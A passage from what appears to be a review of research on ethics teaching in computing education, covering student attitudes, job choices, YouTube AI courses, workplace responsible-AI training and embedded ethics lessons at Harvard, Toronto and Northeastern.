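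Dougherty replies that every abstraction keeps some features of a situation and drops others, and that theory courses teach students to make these choices. In a reduction, for example, students show how to turn every case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. A company that automates hiring is in effect claiming that hiring reduces to classification. Dougherty suggests that after a reduction exercise, students write a short comment about a real system that relies on a reduction like this and name something the reduction fails to preserve.

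The comparison is loose, because a mathematical reduction comes with a proof that the answers match, and nobody has proved this about hiring. But a student who knows what such a proof requires is well placed to notice that it is missing. The CV engineer replaced "Who would do this job well?" with "Whom did this employer choose before?", and the answers can differ for people with career gaps.

Dougherty's use of Rice's theorem is less convincing. Roughly, the theorem is that no program can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about what a program does for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Dougherty concludes that neither automated content moderation nor checks on whether an AI system is "aligned" can give total guarantees. But a filter that sorts posts isn't analysing arbitrary programs, and the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about one particular program.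 An instructor who rushed through this example could leave students with a false idea of both the theorem and the ethical problem.

The neutrality objection is that theorems are true whatever anyone values. Dougherty answers with theorems about values, such as the proofs published in 2017 that some measures of fairness conflict. Suppose a hiring model screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A but only 20 in group B. In both groups, the model passes 80 per cent of the qualified applicants, and 80 per cent of the people it passes are qualified. It must then pass 20 per cent of the unqualified applicants in group A (10 of 50) but 5 per cent of those in group B (4 of 80).

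| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who pass | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of those passed who are qualified | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified people who pass | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The first two measures are the same for both groups, but an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to pass as one in group B. No useful model can make all three measures equal across the groups unless the groups have the same share of qualified people or the model never passes anyone unqualified. Somebody has to decide which measure to give up, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

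This refutes the claim that computing theory has nothing to do with ethics, though a course on abstract machines may never reach these proofs. Dougherty says that leaving such results out is an ethical choice, but every syllabus leaves out a great deal, often for mundane reasons. The original claim still seems fair for a lecture on whether a program will ever stop running.

For instructors who have no time, Dougherty proposes pausing for ten to fifteen minutes after a major theorem. Eight pauses in a term would take 80 minutes to two hours, or a lecture or two. Dougherty also argues that lack of time can't be the real reason instructors leave ethics out, because machine-learning and software engineering courses are just as crowded and have made room for it. That doesn't quite follow, because if ethics matters more in those courses, their instructors have a better reason to cut something else.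 The pauses take little class time, but somebody still has to find good questions and mark the comments. Ready-made material would help, and online resources were what Smith and colleagues' respondents most often found useful.

Dougherty acknowledges that the paper is based on argument rather than data. One question Dougherty lists for future research is whether students would reason any better in later courses.

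All three objections are much weaker for a machine-learning course. Its students already work with data about people and measure a model's errors, so asking who suffers from those errors takes a few minutes and requires no new theory. The algorithms instructor who couldn't think of a suitable issue said the connection to ethics was obvious in machine learning. Yet Saltz and colleagues found that most machine-learning instructors had not put ethics on the syllabus.

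### The most watched AI courses on YouTube

Many programmers learn at least partly outside universities. In a 2021 survey of more than 80,000 software developers, which Engelmann and colleagues cite, about 60 per cent said they had learned to code from online resources such as videos and blogs, and 54 per cent said at school. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

Engelmann and colleagues analysed the 20 most watched introductory AI courses they could find on YouTube. The courses came from universities, training organisations, a company and individual influencers. Together they lasted 92.2 hours and had nearly 50 million views, though fewer viewers, since one person can watch several courses or return to the same one.

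Seventeen of the 20 courses never mentioned ethics. The other three did little more than remark, for example, that people were working on it, and only one of them also mentioned privacy and fairness. No course discussed accountability or discrimination. The word "bias" came up often, but nearly always as the technical name for a number inside a model. Eighteen courses gave an overly positive picture of AI, and some promised high salaries.

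The researchers also looked for introductory courses on AI ethics and found seven with at least a thousand views. These had about 209,000 views in total, and the general courses had more than 200 times as many. None of the 20 general courses' creators had made an ethics course, so viewers couldn't move on to one by the same teacher.

The average course lasted more than four and a half hours, which left time to discuss ethics, although some were only about 15 minutes long and a beginner's video can reasonably leave out a lot. The instructors' own examples often raised ethical questions. Seven courses used face recognition. One instructor marvelled that a program with no medical training could detect tumours with 97 per cent accuracy, but didn't take a sentence to ask what happened to the other 3 per cent of patients.

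The courses date from 2014 to 2023, so newer ones may differ. The study also can't show what viewers learned from the courses, and some viewers were probably taking a university ethics course at the same time.

### Learning responsible AI at work

People who missed ethics at university may still have to learn it for their jobs. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had made responsible AI training materials for practitioners. All 16 practitioners had done some responsible AI work, so they were probably more interested in it than most of their colleagues.

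Few participants had learned about ethics in computer science courses. Some had studied other subjects, and others had taken computing courses that left ethics out. Most had taught themselves at work by searching company documents, reading research papers or following people on social media. One product manager first thought about AI ethics when artists, including a relative, protested that an app's makers had trained it on their art without consent.

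This kind of learning depends a good deal on luck. A new employee may not know whether to search for "fairness" or "responsible AI", and what people find on social media depends on who they follow. One product manager wanted an "authorized dealer of information" but wasn't sure who that would be.

Formal training was often narrow, and much of it taught engineers to calculate whether a model performs worse for some groups, partly because such calculations appeal to them and are easy to mark. One trainer used an exercise on removing gender bias from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The trainer worried that people would conclude they could solve gender bias with "some linear algebra", but also thought that without the exercise they might not care about gender bias at all.

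Other training was mainly about following company procedures. Employees at one company knew it had AI principles but couldn't name one. Learners often wanted exact instructions, while trainers wanted them to think critically because many of the questions had no single right answer. Trainers were also short of time and money. Some employers wanted lessons that took less than an hour. One person who had made training materials said that making them was "not my job anymore".

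This training may prepare people to run a fairness test, but it does much less to help engineers who notice a problem get someone to act on it. Practitioners wanted to learn how to raise concerns with their managers, but trainers struggled to teach this.

### Whether thin coverage changes attitudes

Courses may teach future practitioners to leave ethics to others, but these counts don't establish that they do. A student whose lecturers all say that ethics belongs in another course may come to see it as someone else's subject, and a topic that appears in the last week and not in the exam probably looks optional. Rizvi says that practitioners' beliefs are "mirrored" in education, and cites the YouTube study among her evidence. But attitudes in classrooms and companies could be similar because they have a common cause, such as employers who reward technical skill, or because lecturers brought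 them from earlier jobs.

A lack of ethics teaching doesn't always keep practitioners from working on ethics. Most of those Madaio and colleagues studied had learned no ethics in their computing courses but did responsible AI work anyway. Their experience doesn't show what happens to the average student.

More ethics teaching doesn't guarantee a change either. Abdalla and colleagues checked the universities that most of the students in their study came from. Of these, 56 per cent required a standalone ethics course, and all but one of the rest taught ethics in compulsory parts of other courses. Several of the syllabuses they read used past industry scandals as case studies. They still concluded that the teaching did not seem to prepare students for ethical decisions in their careers, including whom to work for. They had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so the students might have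 been even less prepared without it.

A better test may soon be possible, because Weichert and colleagues noticed that many departments had recently changed their degree requirements, and suspect that some of the changes involved ethics. Where a department made an ethics course compulsory, researchers could compare graduates from just before and just after the change, as with compulsory HCI courses. They would need to ask both groups, a few years into their jobs, what they did the last time a system they were building seemed likely to hurt someone.

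## What computing students learn to value, and how they choose jobs

Students learn what matters from exam questions, from what impresses other members of a coding club, and from what recruiters ask, as well as from the ethics lectures listed on a syllabus. Someone who hears one good lecture on bias and then takes four years of exams that never mention it could reasonably conclude that bias isn't very important. Erin Cech's study of engineering students is the best-known attempt to measure whether students' concern for the public changes during a degree.

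### Engineering students who became less concerned about the public

Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* followed 326 students at four colleges from their first year, some of them until 18 months after graduation. An early version, *Trained To Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), names the colleges as MIT, the University of Massachusetts, Smith and Olin. MIT supplied 55 per cent of the students. Women made up 47 per cent, about twice their usual share of American engineering students.

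Cech used four measures. For three of them, students rated how important each of these was to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. The fourth, "social consciousness", averaged their ratings of how much they personally cared about improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping others in need.

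All four had fallen by the third or fourth year. In an interview for NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), Cech said she had thought the students' beliefs might stay the same, and found the decline "kind of disconcerting". Among those who took engineering jobs, concern had not recovered 18 months after graduation.

A lower score on the career questions is ambiguous. A student may care about the consequences of technology as much as ever but learn from a summer job that nobody gets promoted for understanding them. Her lower score would then reflect what she learned about employers, which may be accurate. The social consciousness measure doesn't have this ambiguity, and it also fell slightly. *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) gives Cech's averages as 2.94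 in the first year and 2.74 later.

Cech blames three beliefs that she thinks students absorb as they become engineers:

- Depoliticisation is the belief that engineers can and should keep social and political questions out of technical work.
- The technical-social dualism is the belief that technical and social skills are separate, and that the technical ones are worth more.
- The meritocratic ideology is the belief that talented people who work hard succeed, and that people who don't succeed have themselves to blame.

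An engineer who held all three could easily ignore the career gaps in the CV-screening example. She would consider hiring people after a long break a policy question and none of her business, and she would leave talking to rejected applicants to someone with softer skills. If she assumed that the employer had always picked the best people, she would think the low scores were fair.

Cech offers these beliefs as an explanation for the decline, but none of the four measures tests whether students hold them, and the decline alone doesn't show that they do. She also asked students what their programmes emphasised. Those who reported more emphasis on ethical and social issues later scored higher on all four measures, which Cech takes as a sign that programmes can influence their students. The 2010 version calls the link causal, which is too strong, because a student who already cares about ethics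 may notice it more in her lectures or choose a college that talks about it.

Cech would put questions about public welfare into ordinary homework and exams, where they count towards the grade, because she doubts that a few extra lectures would do much. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Cech (2014) “Culture of disengagement in engineering education?”*, quotes her warning that "the subtle messages students often receive" about the value of such topics can undo the lesson. Cech, who has degrees in electrical engineering and sociology, told NSPE that when she asked in engineering classes about access and equality, her professor and classmates found the questions very odd.

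She also described a laboratory that was building software to help autistic children recognise emotions in faces. Some visiting high school students couldn't get it to work, and one of them said, correctly, "It doesn't work on black people." Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody had thought to try it on anyone else. Cech calls this bad engineering as well as unfair, because the software didn't do what it was supposed to.

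### Whether concern also falls elsewhere, and in computing

EdTech Magazine (2013) called Cech's sample small and repeated a criticism from the news site Quartz that she should have compared the engineering students with students of other subjects. The missing comparison is the bigger problem, because many people are more idealistic at 18 than at 22, and history students might have changed in the same way.

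Howland and colleagues later tried to repeat part of the study at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines. They asked four questions very close to those in Cech's social consciousness measure, and the average of 278 engineering and technology students hardly moved between 2015 and 2019, from 2.97 to 2.95. (Cech's slides describe a five-point scale and Howland and colleagues used four points, so only the changes are comparable.)

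Some of their other results concern passing responsibility to others. By their final year, more students disagreed that risky uses of new technology are "completely the responsibility of people who use them", and more disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to her employer. Their overall score on a moral disengagement questionnaire stayed level, but they became more inclined to shift responsibility onto authorities and less inclined to spread it over a group or blame the victims. In every survey, they ranked social considerations last of seven in engineering work.

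It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. They covered different colleges and different periods. The students in Howland and colleagues' study lived through the 2016 presidential election and a national debate about race, and came to rate promoting racial understanding as more important. That is one of the four questions in the scale, so its rise may have hidden a decline in the other three. Both studies also relied on volunteers. The safest conclusion is that concern for the public falls during some engineering degrees in some periods, but that learning engineering doesn't make this inevitable.

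For computing students, there is better evidence of low concern for social responsibility than of a decline in it. *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students* (Kreth, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 982 Georgia Tech students at or near graduation, including 184 in computing. One scale measured "professional connectedness", the feeling that one's professional skills bring an obligation to help others. Computing students averaged 4.84 out of 7, compared with 5.28 for the whole sample. Engineering students scored about 0.36 points higher than computing students of the same sex and similar background, and science students scored about 0.79 points higher.

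So applying Cech's findings to computing may understate the problem, at least at Georgia Tech. But Kreth and colleagues surveyed each student only once, so the computing students may have already had a weaker sense of obligation when they arrived, perhaps because people who mainly want to help others tend to choose biology. Only about 9 per cent of invited students gave usable answers.

*Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development* (Schiff, Lee and colleagues, 2025) followed one Georgia Tech year group from just before university to the spring of fourth year. Among the 124 students who completed both surveys, most of them engineers, professional connectedness fell from 5.65 to 5.43, while general awareness of social problems did not change significantly. The students also divided ten imaginary stones among eight reasons for choosing a career. By the end,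 they gave salary 0.39 more stones on average, while the number for helping others had not changed significantly.

Nineteen students, whose mix of majors differed from the surveyed group's, also gave two interviews. These help explain how someone can become more aware of a problem but feel less obliged to work on it. Thirteen had become at least a little more aware, mostly by learning about issues such as racial injustice. But many lost confidence that they could change anything through their work, in some cases after an internship. A computer science student said she had become much more cynical about the technology industry and her potential to affect it. She described "having two different identities" that didn't always agree morally, and expected to pursue social responsibility through side projects or volunteering.

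Most students encountered these issues mainly outside their courses. Only 20 per cent of those surveyed came across social responsibility at least monthly in their major, compared with 59 per cent in conversations with friends and 68 per cent through their own reading and viewing. If that is typical, many students learn about injustice in their free time and come to see it as something to deal with outside work.

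### What courses, clubs and employers reward

Abdalla and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hana Darling-Wolf and Elizabeth Patitsas, who interviewed eight computer science undergraduates at McGill University. The students disagreed about how important ethics was, but agreed that their education, extracurricular activities and job prospects did not reward it.

Darling-Wolf and Patitsas analyse this using "legitimate peripheral participation", a concept from a 1991 book by Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger. Newcomers learn an occupation by doing real work among experienced people. Their participation is legitimate because the others accept them as future members, and peripheral because they start with small tasks. An apprentice tailor who begins by sewing on buttons also learns which mistakes the master minds. A computing student picks up values in a similar way when she joins a coding club or takes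 an internship. If people there admire fast code and never ask who will use it, she learns that a good computer scientist is supposed to care about speed rather than users, even if her ethics lecturer said otherwise.

Darling-Wolf and Patitsas also use the idea of "occupational closure", in which members of an occupation keep its jobs and status for themselves by deciding who counts as qualified. In an article from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, Cech describes engineering as a profession with a monopoly on whole areas of knowledge and practice. Closure can protect the public, as when a country lets only licensed doctors operate. Programmers rarely need a licence, but they can still decide informally what counts as "real" computer science. Darling-Wolf and Patitsas argue that leaving ethics out of that definition excludes interdisciplinary work and people from marginalised groups.

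A study of eight students at one university can't show that anybody was kept out. Recruiters may test programming and not ethics simply because they can check a piece of code in an hour, while a candidate can easily rehearse a concerned answer about fairness. But the students would learn the same lesson either way. Darling-Wolf and Patitsas conclude that ethics has to be in future designers' own interest, and this seems right even if closure isn't the cause.

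In *It's Not Exactly Meant to Be Realistic* (Tran and Fiesler, 2024), 29 students at the University of Colorado Boulder discussed their group projects, which are supposed to resemble work in industry. About two-thirds were graduate students, and only about a third of the 29 had taken a dedicated ethics class. One said of ethical implications, "that's probably another department of the company, right?" Another thought they were the responsibility of "the designers, whoever they are". A third said a software engineer could question a product's impact but might not have the right to change it, because managers and executives also had a say.

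Most of these students had not yet worked with the departments and designers they had in mind, so some practitioners probably believe ethics is another team's job before they start working. It is less clear where the students got this idea. One said that courses focus on what makes someone a good programmer, and so wouldn't cover problems that don't affect how you look as a programmer. Another said a software engineering course taught the process of building software rather than the effects of that software.

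They also had a sensible reason for ignoring harm in these projects, since hardly anyone except the professor would ever use the software. But students practise the steps of building software in these projects, and if no step covers possible harms, they may not think to add one at work. One student wanted the marking scheme to award points for considering harms, because "if they are not asked to do it, people don't do it". Tran and Fiesler note that undergraduates in Boulder's computer science major must take an ethics course, so requiring ethics in one part of a degree evidently doesn't ensure that students apply it in another.

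These studies are evidence of what students believe employers want, and none included observations of job interviews. Some of the beliefs may be out of date, since companies have created more jobs in responsible AI in recent years. Employers could correct such beliefs with little effort. If a few well-known companies asked every machine-learning applicant how they would find out which people a model works poorly for, students would soon start preparing for the question.

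### How job-seekers ranked pay and ethics

A student who chooses an employer is also choosing, to some extent, what her work will be used for, which is why Abdalla and colleagues studied job searches. They told their 129 respondents that the survey was about job preferences, and asked where they had applied before asking about any ethical issue. Respondents ranked six considerations, plus one they could add themselves:

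| Consideration | Average rank (1 is most important) |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Social and ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Ethics came last of the six. The ranking shows respondents' priorities but not how much they cared about ethics, since someone indifferent to it could give the same ranking as someone who cares a good deal but needs to pay rent. A ranking also fits badly with how people often choose jobs. A student might rule out weapons makers first, then compare the remaining jobs by salary and rank pay highest.

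Respondents next rated their concern about five things an employer might do: military work, exploiting workers, damaging the environment, invading privacy and harming people's mental health. For each, they could choose no concern or one of three levels of concern. People with a "slight concern" or a "concern" would avoid teams involved in the activity but would still apply to other teams at the same company. Those with a "strong concern" would not apply to the company at all.

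About 65 per cent of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Those who had applied to a company with a record of an activity that concerned them were shown examples and asked whether this changed their mind. Fifty-five per cent said they were less likely to apply for jobs there.

Many of the other 45 per cent may have been consistent in their views, since someone with a slight concern about military work had already said she would apply to Amazon's other teams. Respondents could also answer that they needed to think about it. The paper doesn't give the number of people behind the figure, but it is probably small, because the table of who already knew about the companies' conduct has only 12 to 17 people for each issue. In 27 of the table's 72 answers, the respondent said the examples were new to them. Those students hadn't set their ethics aside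 when they applied, because they didn't know about the conduct.

In their explanations, some respondents said the responsibility lay with somebody else. One placed the onus primarily on another party, which Abdalla and colleagues describe as managers, and another hoped for legislation. Those concerned about mental health often pointed to lawmakers, society or the users themselves, with one writing "People need more self control". Practitioners name the same groups, but the students did so before they had a product team to pass the question to.

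Others said the company would just hire someone else, but Thompson pointed out that every applicant could use the same excuse. Among those who weren't going to change their decision, about a fifth said that prestige and salary outweighed their concerns, about a fifth wanted to know more about the particular role, and about a fifth thought such companies were impossible to avoid or made some other moral argument.

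Abdalla and colleagues classify the explanations of 18 per cent of respondents as moral disengagement. One of these respondents didn't mind mass data collection because they had nothing to hide. That might be a way to quiet a guilty conscience, or it might be what the person thinks about privacy. A few students clearly held different moral views from the researchers. One wrote of military work, "It would be an honor to serve my country through my work". Nearly half of the final-year students and recent graduates had no concern about military uses, and at least some of them had thought about the question and reached a different answer from the researchers.

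### What students think other students believe

For each issue, respondents also chose the statement that best described the views of most computer science graduates looking for work. They generally thought that others cared less than they did:

| Employer's conduct | Said it didn't concern them | Said it didn't concern most graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting workers | 17% | 30% |
| Damaging the environment | 21% | 37% |
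| Harming mental health | 26% | 43% |

The difference for exploited workers was not statistically significant. Abdalla and colleagues report a sharper contrast for strong concern. On privacy, 22 per cent of respondents were strongly concerned themselves, but only 1 per cent thought most graduates were.

That comparison is misleading, because the question asked for one statement to describe the majority. On privacy, the most common answer was a slight concern. If every respondent had known that, they would all have chosen "slight concern" for most graduates and none would have chosen "strong concern", though 22 per cent held that view. The 1 per cent is therefore close to what well-informed people would have answered. The same goes for military work, where "no concern" was the most common view and so correctly described the others.

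The figures in the table are more reliable. Respondents were again most often slightly concerned about the environment and mental health, yet 37 per cent thought most graduates had no concern about the environment, and 43 per cent thought the same about mental health. They were wrong about the people who took the survey, but may have been right about graduates in general if students who care about these issues are more likely to fill in an unpaid survey.

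If students do underestimate one another, the mistake could reinforce itself. A student who thinks her classmates don't care has a reason to keep quiet about an employer, and her silence makes her look unconcerned to them. One student who helped with the research asked not to be thanked by name, fearing that the work's political nature could harm their career. Similarly, an engineer who believes she is the only one troubled by a project is unlikely to start a petition, and a manager who hears no complaints may think everyone is happy. In ten minutes, a class could answer such questions anonymously, see the results, and learn whether they had been wrong about each other.

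### Ethics teaching and the job market

Almost all the universities that Abdalla and colleagues checked had compulsory ethics teaching. But the study had no comparison group of students who hadn't been taught ethics, so the low ranking can't show that the teaching failed. The sample also included 39 students who were neither in their final year nor recently graduated, and some of them may not have reached their ethics course yet.

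Most of the courses also had not taught what the survey tested. Abdalla and colleagues read syllabuses from the six universities with the most respondents, and only one explicitly treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities. A course can teach students to find bias in a model without addressing whether they should work for Meta. If a student then takes a job at Meta and finds bias in a model there, the course has arguably succeeded, although the survey might count her application as a conflict with her values.

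What courses cover may affect which issues students worry about. Abdalla and colleagues cite an earlier review of technology ethics syllabuses in which none dealt with military uses and just over half covered privacy and surveillance. In their own study of final-year students and recent graduates, 30 per cent had more than a slight concern about military work, compared with 42 per cent for privacy. The working engineers whom Widder and colleagues surveyed mentioned military uses more than anything else, but some of them had worked on drones. The students were most concerned about exploited workers, at 46 per cent, but people can object to forced labour without having taken a computing course.

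The job market probably explains much of the rest. One respondent would take "an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". Others wrote that they would be grateful for any computing job, or that they were in no position to restrict their search. Abdalla and colleagues report a youth unemployment rate of 14.5 per cent in Canada, and Canadian respondents were much more likely to describe desperation. Americans more often mentioned the size of the reward, and one said their application depended on how much the company would pay for their morals.

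Two students might object equally to a company's treatment of its warehouse workers, but one has three other offers and the other has sent out 200 other applications and heard nothing. If the first turns the company down and the second accepts, the difference is in how much each would lose by refusing, which an ethics lecturer can do little to change.

Financial need doesn't fully explain these choices, though. Several respondents wanted a famous name on their CV, and many people choose computing for the pay, so ethics might have ranked low even in a boom. The university seems to matter too. Among final-year students and recent graduates, 22 of the 27 from Toronto and Waterloo had applied to one of the five big companies, but only 6 of the 15 from Queen's had. Those companies recruit actively at Toronto and Waterloo, where the culture is also more competitive. The samples are tiny, but the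 difference fits the McGill students' impression that people learn what to want from those around them.

Repeating the survey when jobs are plentiful would help show whether students rank ethics low because they need a job or because they care less about it. If similar students with similar courses then ranked ethics higher, the job market had been keeping its ranking low. Abdalla and colleagues also suggest making it easier for graduates to afford to turn down employers they object to. In the United States, law graduates who go into public service can have their student loans forgiven, and a similar scheme could support computing graduates who work for governments, charities or public-interest technology groups. This would give students who object to an employer somewhere else to apply, though it wouldn't influence those who see no problem.

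## Whether ethics lessons inside technical courses change anything

If students learn what matters from the work that counts towards their degree, discussing bias in one course and building models in another could easily lead them to conclude that the two have little to do with each other, even if the ethics course is taught well. Abdalla and colleagues report that a growing number of scholars think separate ethics courses reinforce this view. Embedded ethics is an attempt to avoid this by putting short ethics lessons inside technical courses.

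Erin Cech makes a similar argument in the University of Michigan College of Engineering's *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024). She thinks that discussing public welfare in a course for students' major sends them "a powerful signal" that it matters. This is plausible, but students could also conclude that ethics matters less than the technical material, because an embedded lesson may take up only one class out of 25, while a compulsory ethics course takes up a whole term.

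### Philosophers in Harvard's computer science courses

The best-known programme is Harvard's Embedded EthiCS, which began in 2017. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) explain in *Embedded EthiCS* that it grew out of two elective courses combining computing with ethics. Each course had 24 to 36 students, and in recent years 140 to 150 had applied. Even students committed to ethical reasoning quickly lost sight of it when working on a technical design.

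That is a problem of attention rather than attitude, much like that of the Finnish developers who seemed to think of possible harms only when an interviewer asked. Grosz and colleagues wanted to "habituate" students to thinking about ethics while they do technical work. They hoped lessons in many courses would have a compounding effect, and didn't expect any single lesson to form this habit.

For each course, the professor and a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in philosophy pick a topic that raises an ethical question, and the philosopher prepares one or two class sessions and an assignment. The pilot covered 14 courses in three semesters. By 2023, according to Dougherty's count, the programme had added lessons to courses in every major area of computer science except the theory of computation.

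### A machine-learning lesson on hiring

The pilot's lesson for an introductory machine-learning course shows how this works. The ethical question is whether an accurate model can still discriminate.

The philosopher first gave a short presentation on what makes discrimination wrong. The class then discussed an employer whose hiring decisions correlated with applicants' race. The employer's procedure had a sound business reason but was also the product of historical injustice. Students considered the case under two kinds of theory. Roughly, anti-classification theories object to treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, while anti-subordination theories object to practices that keep a disadvantaged group in a worse position.

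Suppose the CV-screening model never sees an applicant's sex but gives low scores to people with career gaps, many of whom are mothers. The model may be acceptable under an anti-classification theory, since it applies the same rule to everyone, but it would probably be wrong under an anti-subordination theory, because it makes returning to work harder for mothers.

The class then returned to mathematics. The students used the two kinds of theory to discuss both the conflicts among formal measures of fairness and the public argument over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Their assignment was to design a hiring algorithm that reduced unequal effects on different groups and produced good results for the labour market, and then to defend their choices.

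This assignment is much better than a lecture on why bias is bad, because the students had to make and justify a technical decision. But they already knew from the assignment that fairness was the problem. A harder test would be to give them an ordinary hiring dataset a year later, ask for the most accurate model, and see who asks about the career gaps.

Harvard evaluated the pilot with a short student survey after each session. In every course listed in the results, which omit the machine-learning course, at least 80 per cent of respondents found the session interesting, and between 73 and 100 per cent wanted to learn more about ethics in future computing courses. The survey shows that students don't necessarily resent ethics lessons, but students can enjoy a class and forget it by the following week. Grosz and colleagues recognised this and wanted to measure the effects over several years.

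### The Toronto trials

Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto ran a better test, with a comparison group. In the winter term of 2021, they added two ethics lessons on COVID-19 contact tracing to a second computing course for computer science majors. Contact tracing involves a trade-off between privacy and public health, and students had to argue from an assigned point of view, such as that of a health professional or a person who cared most about privacy. They also did a writing task worth 1 per cent of their grade.

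Students answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them, once at the start of the study and once at the end. So did students on a different second computing course, which had no ethics lessons. Somerset, in *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, gives the average scores out of 42:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
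|---|---|---|---|
| Two ethics lessons (217 students) | 28.14 | 32.39 | +4.25 |
| No ethics lessons (624 students) | 27.87 | 28.21 | +0.34 |

The students who had the lessons gained about 3.9 points more than the others, or roughly two-thirds of a point per question. That is a substantial change for two lessons, and it is unlikely to be due to chance in groups of this size.

The lessons may not have caused all of the change. Students were not randomly assigned to courses, and women made up 24 per cent of those who had the lessons but 38 per cent of the others. Still, the two groups started with almost the same score, so the students who had the lessons did not simply care more to begin with. The topic may also have helped, because contact tracing was in the news in early 2021 and affected all the students. A lesson on database design might have had less effect.

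In a second study, published in 2023, Horton and colleagues looked at students who had ethics lessons in more than one course. According to a summary by Abdalla and colleagues, students again gained confidence after a first lesson, but those who had several lessons in the same term gained no more than those who had one. Scores fell between terms, and lessons in later terms returned them to their earlier level.

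An occasional lesson seems to be enough to maintain the effect, which is good news for departments with little time to spare. The results are less encouraging for Harvard's theory that the lessons form a habit. If they did, one would expect the effect to build up, or at least to last through the holidays, but it seems to fade until another lesson renews it.

The scores may also miss growth in skill, because they measure interest and confidence, which can move in a different direction. A student who has had five lessons on bias may feel less confident than one who has had only one, because she knows how much she could overlook. To find out whether the later lessons taught students anything, researchers would have to give them a flawed system and count the problems they found.

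### Northeastern students who leave ethics to compliance boards

In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues describe several attitudes about whose job ethics is that they often meet when teaching embedded ethics at Northeastern University in Boston. Some students think technology is just a tool, so only the user can do wrong with it. Others admit that design choices raise moral concerns but would leave these to a compliance or oversight board. A third group would only check what the law allows.

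In autumn 2021, Kopec and colleagues ran ethics lessons lasting one or two class periods in five courses, including two on AI and machine learning. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't change them to fit the results. Students rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5 before and after the lessons, and 189 students gave usable answers both times.

| Statement, shortened | Before | After |
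|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| It is important to consider the moral implications of each design choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Check: before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

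The last statement was a check for changes unrelated to the lessons. An ethics class can't alter how sure students were about their degree before they started it, yet agreement with this statement rose by 0.08 points. Agreement that designers should consider moral implications rose by the same amount, so we can't credit the lessons with that change. The changes on values in design and on the law were significantly larger than the change on the check statement.

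Agreement with the statement about moral implications could not rise much, because 64 per cent of students had already chosen the strongest level of agreement before the first lesson. The statement also doesn't specify who should consider those implications, so even a student who would leave everything to the compliance board could fully agree with it. A statement such as "If I notice that my model treats a group unfairly, dealing with it is part of my job" would have tested the attitude that Kopec and colleagues describe.

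Students were more positive when asked directly about the lessons. On average, they gave 4.03 out of 5 to the statement that the lessons had motivated them to help address ethical concerns in their careers. They gave only 2.58 to the claim that the lessons had made them better programmers, so they weren't just being polite. But people are often wrong about what will motivate them in five years, and the study had no comparison group.

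### The Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index

Each of these studies used its own questions, so their results are hard to compare. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) tested a 29-statement questionnaire that any department could use. It measures what people believe about technology, what they think a software engineer's training should include, and whether they think they can do anything about an ethical problem.

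Padiyath and colleagues gave it to two online samples of people in the United States who had studied computing. The second sample had 464 people with an average age of 29, of whom 58 per cent were undergraduates. They also answered whether they had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism. The researchers then compared people who had and hadn't, adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and whether they were still students. (A coefficient of 0 means no association.)

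| What the statements measure | Association with having taken a course |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own ability to deal with ethical issues | 0.30 |
| Belief that workplaces respond to ethical concerns | 0.27 |
| Belief that technology can solve any problem | 0.17 |
| Valuing ethics in a software engineer's training | 0.11 |
| Valuing marginalised people's perspectives | 0.08 (not significant) |

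Not all of these results are good. The third row includes agreement that a large enough dataset can overcome any bias in how people collected it. This is false for the CV-screening model, because ten times as many decisions by the same employer would contain the same preference against career gaps. Believing that workplaces respond to concerns isn't obviously an improvement either. The engineer whose client and manager both dismissed his worries about the insurance software would have scored low on that belief, and he would have been right about his own workplace.

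Respondents also valued technical training more than ethics training, by 5.20 to 4.63 on a six-point scale. This gap is not very worrying, because an engineer can think programming matters more than ethics in a programmer's training and still consider it her job to check whom her model rejects. More than three-quarters of respondents at least somewhat valued ethics training.

The survey can't show that the courses caused any of these differences, because it measured courses and attitudes at the same time. As with separate degree programmes, the people who chose an ethics course may have been different to begin with. Richer universities might also be more likely both to offer ethics courses and to have graduates who get jobs at companies that listen to staff. Those graduates would then believe that workplaces respond to concerns, whatever they learned in class. Adjusting for age and gender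 doesn't rule out either possibility. For the same reason, the courses may not have caused the greater faith in technology.

Padiyath and colleagues also asked only about dedicated courses, so their results are not direct evidence about embedded lessons. The index would be more useful if a department gave it to students before and after the lessons, and to similar students who had none.

### Whether trained engineers behave differently

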